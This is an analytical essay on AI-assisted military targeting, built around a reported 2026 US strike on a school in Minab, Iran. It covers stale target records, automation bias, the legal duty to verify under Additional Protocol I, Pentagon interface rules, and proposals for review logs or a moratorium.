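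Satellite imagery had shown the change for years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account of images from 2013 and 2016. Torpey summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the later images and on an analyst's note.

| Year | Evidence about the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Imagery shows the school and the base in one compound |
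| 2016 | Imagery shows a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school |
| 2017 | Builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances |
| 2018 | Imagery shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notices changes and records them in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| 2026 | The target record still lists a Revolutionary Guard facility |

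The visual check had therefore at least partly worked seven years before the strike. Someone saw that the site had changed and recorded it, but the note never reached the people who prepared the attack. The New Arab similarly reports that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings did not get into the database. This may be the same episode described by a different source. Either way, better imagery would not have fixed the failure to pass on the findings. A reviewer's correction protects people only if it changes the target record or at least appears beside it.

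Anyone viewing the imagery also had to weigh it against a description that looked official. An entry for a Revolutionary Guard compound in a database of military sites does not show whether anyone has ever doubted it. The next analyst starts from that entry, and copying it into a new target list makes the old judgement look recent.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

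These commanders had already heard that the information was old, so a date label on the image would have added nothing for them. It could still have helped a later reviewer who had not seen the alerts. But clearer labelling does not remove the problem when the people in charge know that information is old and choose to proceed. They need a rule that puts the target on hold until somebody has checked it, or a person with the power to stop them.

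Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If the reviewers noticed anything odd, they commonly asked for a closer comparison of images using computer vision. It is unclear whether anyone requested that for Minab. This safeguard is weak because the software, which is good at finding changes, is used only after a person has become suspicious.

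Staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm might have become suspicious sooner. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by roughly 90 percent across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, even the ten-person team could not have studied each one at length.

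Most of these details come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to commanders or other agencies. But CNN and Bloomberg reported similar failures, and anyone can check parts of the account against commercial satellite images. The evidence that the record was wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence about who ignored which warning and why.

### The unpublished inquiry

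Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment reached the same conclusion. An official told NPR that the investigation would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings in April.

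Central Command did not release the findings. In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July a US official told Cohen the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

The military had also left out a review that would have concentrated on the imagery. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged, and analysts finished these within a week for this strike. In the third, they review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July and that this was unprecedented for a strike of such importance.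 The US official disagreed, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

Even if the official is right, the secrecy had a drawback. The sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If the same database contained other schools or clinics with old military entries, the people using it needed to know quickly how the error had got through.

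By September the inquiry's report had been almost complete for months. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, which Torpey groups into bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on AI. In mid-October, Crust News cited another Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Shalev, the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, and the administration had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

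### The dispute over AI's part in the strike

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite imagery and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more information than people and could have found the school by looking more closely at the images or searching the internet.

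Officials from the inquiry later gave Bloomberg a less flattering account of the software's role. As Torpey relates, planners entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system, expecting it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this.

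These accounts can be reconciled. The error was in a record that people had written and failed to update, and neither account describes a classifier mislabelling an image of the school as a military building. Maven then appears to have ranked that record among many others. This is consistent with Klare's (2026) report, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that officials used the system to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. The strike is therefore poor evidence that image classifiers mistake schools for bases. It is better evidence of automation bias, since people seem to have taken the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound.

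How the Pentagon and Palantir set up the platform is also in question. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some. Palantir was evidently able to build such a check, though nobody may have asked for one before.

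Who is to blame depends partly on whether the alerts that CNN described appeared in Maven. If they appeared only in another program, a planner could have worked through a list in Maven without seeing them, and the design would deserve much of the blame. If they did appear in Maven, the responsibility lies more with the commanders who bypassed them.

Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the mistake is plausible only for a system designed to look for reasons to remove targets, because a system that produces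 and ranks targets can work exactly as designed and still list a school as a target.

### What a reviewer could have seen

Whether a paired display would have saved the school depends on which image it showed. The 2013 image would have matched the target record, because both described the site before the school had its own wall and gate. A reviewer comparing them would have found no contradiction and might have become more confident in the mistake.

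A recent image would have been much better, but a reviewer who believed the record could have found a military explanation for nearly everything the image showed. Bases also have walls, sports pitches and open ground where people line up in rows. The strike fell on a Saturday, the first day of the school week in Iran, so an image taken the day before would probably have shown an empty yard.

Even for a reviewer who reasons well, the target record can strongly outweigh the imagery. Suppose that a site must be either a base or a school, that the record lists it as a base, and that the reviewer thinks 98 percent of target records are right. Before looking at the imagery, the reviewer should put the odds that the site is a base at 49 to 1. Also suppose that the imagery shows a playing field and an inner wall, a combination five times as common at schools as at bases. The reviewer should then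 lower the odds to about 10 to 1, which still leaves a 91 percent chance that the site is a base.

Now suppose 2 percent of military sites pass into civilian use each year. After 11 years, one record in five would be wrong, so a reviewer who knew the record's age would start with odds of only 4 to 1 that the site was still a base. The same field and wall would lower the chance of a base to 44 percent. Knowing the record's age would make a site that had seemed fairly safe to target more likely to be a school, even though the image is identical. Confirmation bias would make matters worse, because a reviewer who explained away the playing field would stay near the starting figure.

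Comparing the old and new images provides stronger evidence than the new image alone, because it shows that the wall was built after the record was made. A navy has little reason to wall off one of its own buildings and give it a separate gate to the street. Suppose, for illustration, that this combination is 50 times as common among buildings that have left military hands as among those that haven't. Even a reviewer who expects 98 percent of records to be correct should then put the odds that the building is still military at about even.

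This comparison would have taken little time. At two minutes per site, analysts can compare old and new images of 1,000 targets in about 33 person-hours, and they can do it for fixed sites long before a war. Software could do a first pass, but it would flag many sites, since most bases gain a road, a wall or a building in ten years. A person would still have to decide which changes matter.

Reviewers would also do better if they described the site before reading the record. Someone who sees painted walls, a pitch and playground markings could well say "a school" if asked what the place is, but if asked to confirm that it is a Revolutionary Guard compound, they can easily explain each feature as part of the compound. Nobody has published a test of this with target imagery, but the reasoning is the same as for hiding an AI label until the reviewer has answered.

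Satellite imagery could not have shown the school's name or timetable. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An enemy could list a barracks as a school, so an armed force can't trust every such listing. But a school listing at the same location as a playground would have given reviewers good reason to hold the strike until someone found out who was inside.

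## The legal duty to verify and the power to stop a strike

A reviewer's doubt can prevent a mistaken strike only if someone with authority over the strike acts on it. In the worked example with 1,000 vehicles, the better reviewer rejected 38 of the 47.5 falsely flagged trucks and, by mistake, 4.5 launchers. Suppose an officer overrules half of those rejections at random. The list of accepted vehicles then has 28.5 trucks and about 43 launchers, so launchers make up 60 percent of it instead of 81 percent. The share of falsely flagged trucks caught has in effect fallen from 80 percent to 40 percent, although the reviewer judged the pictures just as well.

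### Article 57 and the states it binds

The main written rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(a) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, meaning something they may lawfully attack. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

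The duty to verify falls on planners and commanders. Lawyers generally agree that the duty to cancel also applies to the people carrying out the attack. If a reviewer notices the pipes after the commander has approved the strike, the force must still call it off if it can. Whether it can depends partly on the weapon. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and recent versions accept a new target in flight, but nobody can recall an artillery rocket.

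The treaty's Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians, such as a home or school, is being used for military action, they must presume it is not. Neither article specifies the level of doubt as a percentage. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that the rule on people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment.

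These presumptions help only if somebody has a doubt. In the invented calculation about the school in Minab, a reviewer who trusted the target record put the chance that the site was a base at 91 percent, and one who knew the record's age put it at 44 percent. The second reviewer is in doubt, but the first might see no reason to stop. The information on the screen therefore affects whether the legal protection applies.

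More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so it did not bind any of the three in their 2026 war. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes Article 57 as an American obligation, but customary law is the firmer basis. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be customary in both civil wars and wars between states.

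Customary law is less settled on how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. The Pentagon long denied in its law-of-war manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### What "feasible" requires

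A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch takes this definition from a related treaty on mines and booby traps. A crew under fire can check less than a planner who has a week.

Wolf interprets the definition as a comparison in which attackers must take a precaution if the harm it spares civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as extra staff, delay, danger to their own troops or targets that get away. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, five-minute checks caught 33 more false alarms than 20-second checks and required about ten extra reviewers for a day. If nothing else were at stake, a force could hardly claim that ten people's time outweighed 33 mistaken strikes. The comparison is harder if the labels identify launchers that may fire at a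 city during those five minutes.

Wolf's test requires numbers that armed forces rarely publish and may not have. Wolf treats measuring the false-alarm rate as the first precaution, because a commander who doesn't know the rate can't judge what a further check would achieve. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, halving the rate prevents 10 mistaken strikes. If one in 100 is wrong, halving the rate prevents one mistaken strike for every 200 proposals, so a burdensome precaution may no longer be mandatory. The number of proposals also matters, because at 5,000 a day the same reduction would still prevent 25 mistaken strikes.

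Lawyers also disagree about time pressure that attackers create themselves. Wolf counts delay as a military disadvantage. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. The organization refers readers to a 2025 article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo on the legal challenges that decision support systems pose across the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps from choosing targets to assessing the damage.

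This is an advocacy group's interpretation, but it fits the purpose of the rule. If attackers could shorten every deadline and then plead a lack of time, the duty to verify would mean little. The argument is weaker when the target is a launcher preparing to fire, because the enemy sets that deadline.

### Checks before the label reaches the reviewer

Legal writing on decision support systems, including a 2024 article by Bo and Dorsey, has focused on the operator, especially on how much time the operator has to decide. Wolf adds precautions that a force can take at stages other than the operator's decision. The table applies Wolf's stages to the truck with the pipes.

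| Stage | Question to settle | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which kinds of object may the force attack? | Planners treat every truck on a supply road as military |
| Choice of method | Who or what will sort the objects? | They use a classifier that has never seen the local terrain |
| Choice of features | Which signs count as evidence? | "Long tube on a flatbed" also fits a load of pipes |
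| Classification | Does this object have those signs? | The software or the reviewer misreads the picture |
| Identification and location | Is this the right object, and where is it? | The weapon hits a similar truck nearby |

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. In one of Wolf's examples, planners carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, but their work achieves nothing because they order pilots to attack from too high up to tell it from similar-looking civilian factories. In a real case, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war after mistaking it for a different building.

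The argument is persuasive, and Wolf quotes a passage that supports it. The passage comes from a committee's report to the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, so it carries less weight than a judgment. According to the report, a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about targets. A system in which an analyst's note about a new school never reaches the main targeting database falls short of that standard, even if the final reviewer looks carefully.

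The choice of features matters because software often relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany a target but don't themselves make it one. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Changing phones often, which reports about Lavender mention, is a much weaker sign of membership in an armed group. Combining many weak signs can help, but a force must then decide how many a person has to show to be classified as a target.

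In an example from Wolf, people who show every sign are targets 99 percent of the time, but only half of the real targets show them all. Lowering the requirement to 90 percent of the signs would find more real targets but also put more civilians on the list. The reviewer receives the resulting list and may never learn that someone chose how many signs to require.

### When looking at the image is enough

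Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch the software's mistakes. The first is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the data the AI used and asks, "Does this look right?" The second is a check against a feature that the AI has not used.

Checking a new feature of a proposed target may still miss most errors. Soldiers using Lavender reportedly checked whether each proposed target was male. If 10 of every 100 wrongly listed people were women, a perfect check would catch those 10 and miss the 90 men.

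An operator who looks at the sensor imagery behind a label mainly checks whether the label is plausible, but may also notice an object the classifier was never trained to recognise, such as a cement mixer. Article 57 prescribes no particular method, so a visual check can count as verification. Whether it is sufficient depends on what the image can show and on what else the force could feasibly have done to verify the target.

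If the picture clearly shows the open ends of pipes, the reviewer can reject the label "missile launcher" without other evidence. If it shows a tank firing in open country, a second source would add little. If it shows only a blur, looking at it again won't help much, and a reviewer who can get a frame from another angle in ten seconds should do so. An image alone will seldom be enough for a house or a warehouse, because it rarely establishes how people use the building.

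A second source helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so another program's analysis of the same photograph would probably not be enough.

Article 57 does not mention photographs, so whether attackers must look at imagery they already have is a question of feasibility. The tribunal passage is relevant here too, since it calls on commanders to have their forces "use available technical means to properly identify targets". If a reviewer can open a recent picture with one click and has time to do so, a planner would struggle to explain why nobody did. The two-minute comparison of old and new images described earlier is also hard to call impracticable before a planned war. The planner would have a better excuse if the reviewer had no access to the system holding the image, but the commander might then have to explain why the force had organised its data that way.

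As another precaution, Just Security proposes testing whether targeting software recognises the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. These emblems mark medical and relief workers whom the Geneva Conventions protect. The article finds no specific Pentagon requirement for such a test. Under its proposal, software would fail if it recommended a strike where one of the emblems was present. Commanders would also certify before deployment that the software takes account of local aid groups.

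The proposal would give the reviewer a warning that an ordinary label lacks, but only if a marking is visible in the image. An emblem one metre wide is about three pixels wide in 30-centimetre satellite imagery, and a thermal camera may not show painted markings at all. The warning also would not have helped at an unmarked school. A missing warning must therefore not count as evidence that a site is military.

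### The Pentagon's rules on interfaces

American policy on weapon interfaces is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) as the latest version. That version requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. They must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

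The 2012 text, which Puscas quotes in the United Nations study, required "traceable" feedback instead. That word suggested that someone could follow an output back to its origin. The 2023 version partly offsets the change by requiring data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Neither requirement obliges the designer to show the operator the picture behind a label. A screen could meet the interface rules by showing that the detector is running normally while the detector mislabels the truck as a launcher.

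The directive applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An armed drone that points out possible targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous, so the interface rules apply to it. A program that labels satellite pictures on an analyst's computer is probably not covered, even if its output leads to a strike an hour later. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify because users can go from a label to an attack order in the same program. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that connects these steps as a weapon system in its own right.

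New rules may already have replaced the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions. The memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but also for removing barriers to rapid deployment. A yearly review could extend the interface rules to decision-support systems, or loosen the rules for all systems.

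Congress is considering writing parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would require human judgement without detailing what that means in practice. It would also make the Pentagon report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. That reporting requirement might not cover a mistaken strike that began with a wrong label on an analyst's screen.

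Suppliers' own limits on how their AI models are used may matter less in future. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The legal requirements for a human check, and whether anyone can enforce them, then become more important.

### Rejecting, deferring and recording

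Directive 3000.09 does not specify what happens when a reviewer disagrees with a label. A workable procedure would start by adding a "cannot tell" button to "accept" and "reject". Without it, a reviewer looking at a blurred truck has to claim more certainty than the picture allows. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the software should withhold the label.

Someone must then respond to each objection. That person should have the authority to stop the strike and should not have proposed the target. If reviewers objected to 100 of 1,000 labels and an officer spent three minutes on each objection, the work would take five hours, less than one shift. The officer could order another picture, drop the target or overrule the reviewer, but would have to write down why. When a launcher is about to fire, the commander may have to decide before the officer has fully answered the objection, and the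 record should show that too.

A rejection also has to stay on record with the object. Otherwise, the software may flag the same truck on the next drone pass and send it to someone who doesn't know about the first decision. If three reviewers each catch 80 percent of false alarms and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly accepts the truck is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Reviewers should therefore see earlier rejections and the reasons for them, though preferably after recording their own first answer. They must also be able to reopen the case when new evidence arrives, because some rejected vehicles will be real launchers.

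A log would let the force find out afterwards where a check failed.

| Entry in the log | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The image as it appeared, including any marks | Whether the pipes were visible to the reviewer |
| The date and source of the image | Whether it was out of date |
| How long it was on the screen | Whether there was time for a proper look |
| The decision and a short reason | What the reviewer thought the object was |
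| The reply to any objection, with a name | Who overruled the doubt, and why |

Keeping the exact image the reviewer saw matters because a sharper copy might persuade investigators that the reviewer had missed something obvious. A thousand of the small crops described earlier take up about 120 megabytes, so a year's worth would fit on an ordinary phone.

A log is imperfect evidence of care, because people can open the right data without taking it in, as happened in the spacecraft experiment. Reviewers who know that a superior reads the log may also start protecting themselves. They might reject too many classifications if they expect blame for civilian deaths, or accept too many if they expect blame for a launcher that escapes. Mixing in cases with known answers would reveal either habit.

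A log also cannot make anyone heed a warning. At Minab, a record that commanders had bypassed the alerts would not have saved the school, though it could have shortened the later dispute over who saw which warning.

Outsiders would need access to at least part of the record. Just Security has urged Congress to make the Pentagon disclose when targeting algorithms contributed to civilian harm, even if they only supported a human decision. The military's reply to Airwars about the strikes in Iraq showed that it could not comply without keeping such records.

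### A moratorium or regulated use

In a June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states keep unreliable or unlawfully gathered data out of targeting, require systems to be predictable and explainable, and are open about how they use them. People would also need to keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can mentally handle.

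The briefing gives three main reasons: armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, the pace of attacks leaves too little time for precautions, and users defer to outputs whose weaknesses they can't see. The experiments and the war in Iran provide some support for all three. A paired display addresses only part of the third problem, because it can reveal that a truck is mislabeled but not that a database entry is wrong.

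The case for regulated use depends on how it compares with people working alone. Wolf points out that AI-supported targeting need not produce more false alarms than they do. If a tested system with a human check produced fewer, going back to people alone could lead to more civilian deaths, and forces would also lose the software's help in spotting bystanders. But this argument requires evidence that the system and its human check together make fewer mistakes at the pace the force actually works, and no armed force has published that evidence.

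The phrase "as the basis for" can be read in two ways. A strict reading would rule out a strike on any vehicle that software had detected first. A looser reading would allow software to direct a person's attention, provided that the person independently established what the vehicle was. The looser reading is close to regulated use with a strong visual check, and a force would need the logs described above to prove compliance.

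A moratorium and regulated use are both hard to enforce. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a target came from an algorithm, so the states most likely to observe a moratorium may be those that already check carefully. Under regulated use, the force that wants to strike quickly also runs the check.

Human Rights Watch itself says that different uses of military AI need different responses, which suggests a narrower pause. The case for a pause is strongest where a reviewer cannot verify the AI's output by eye, as with lists of suspected fighters or buildings chosen from old records. It is weaker for tanks and launchers in open country, where a reviewer can see a mistake in the imagery and delay can lead to deaths.
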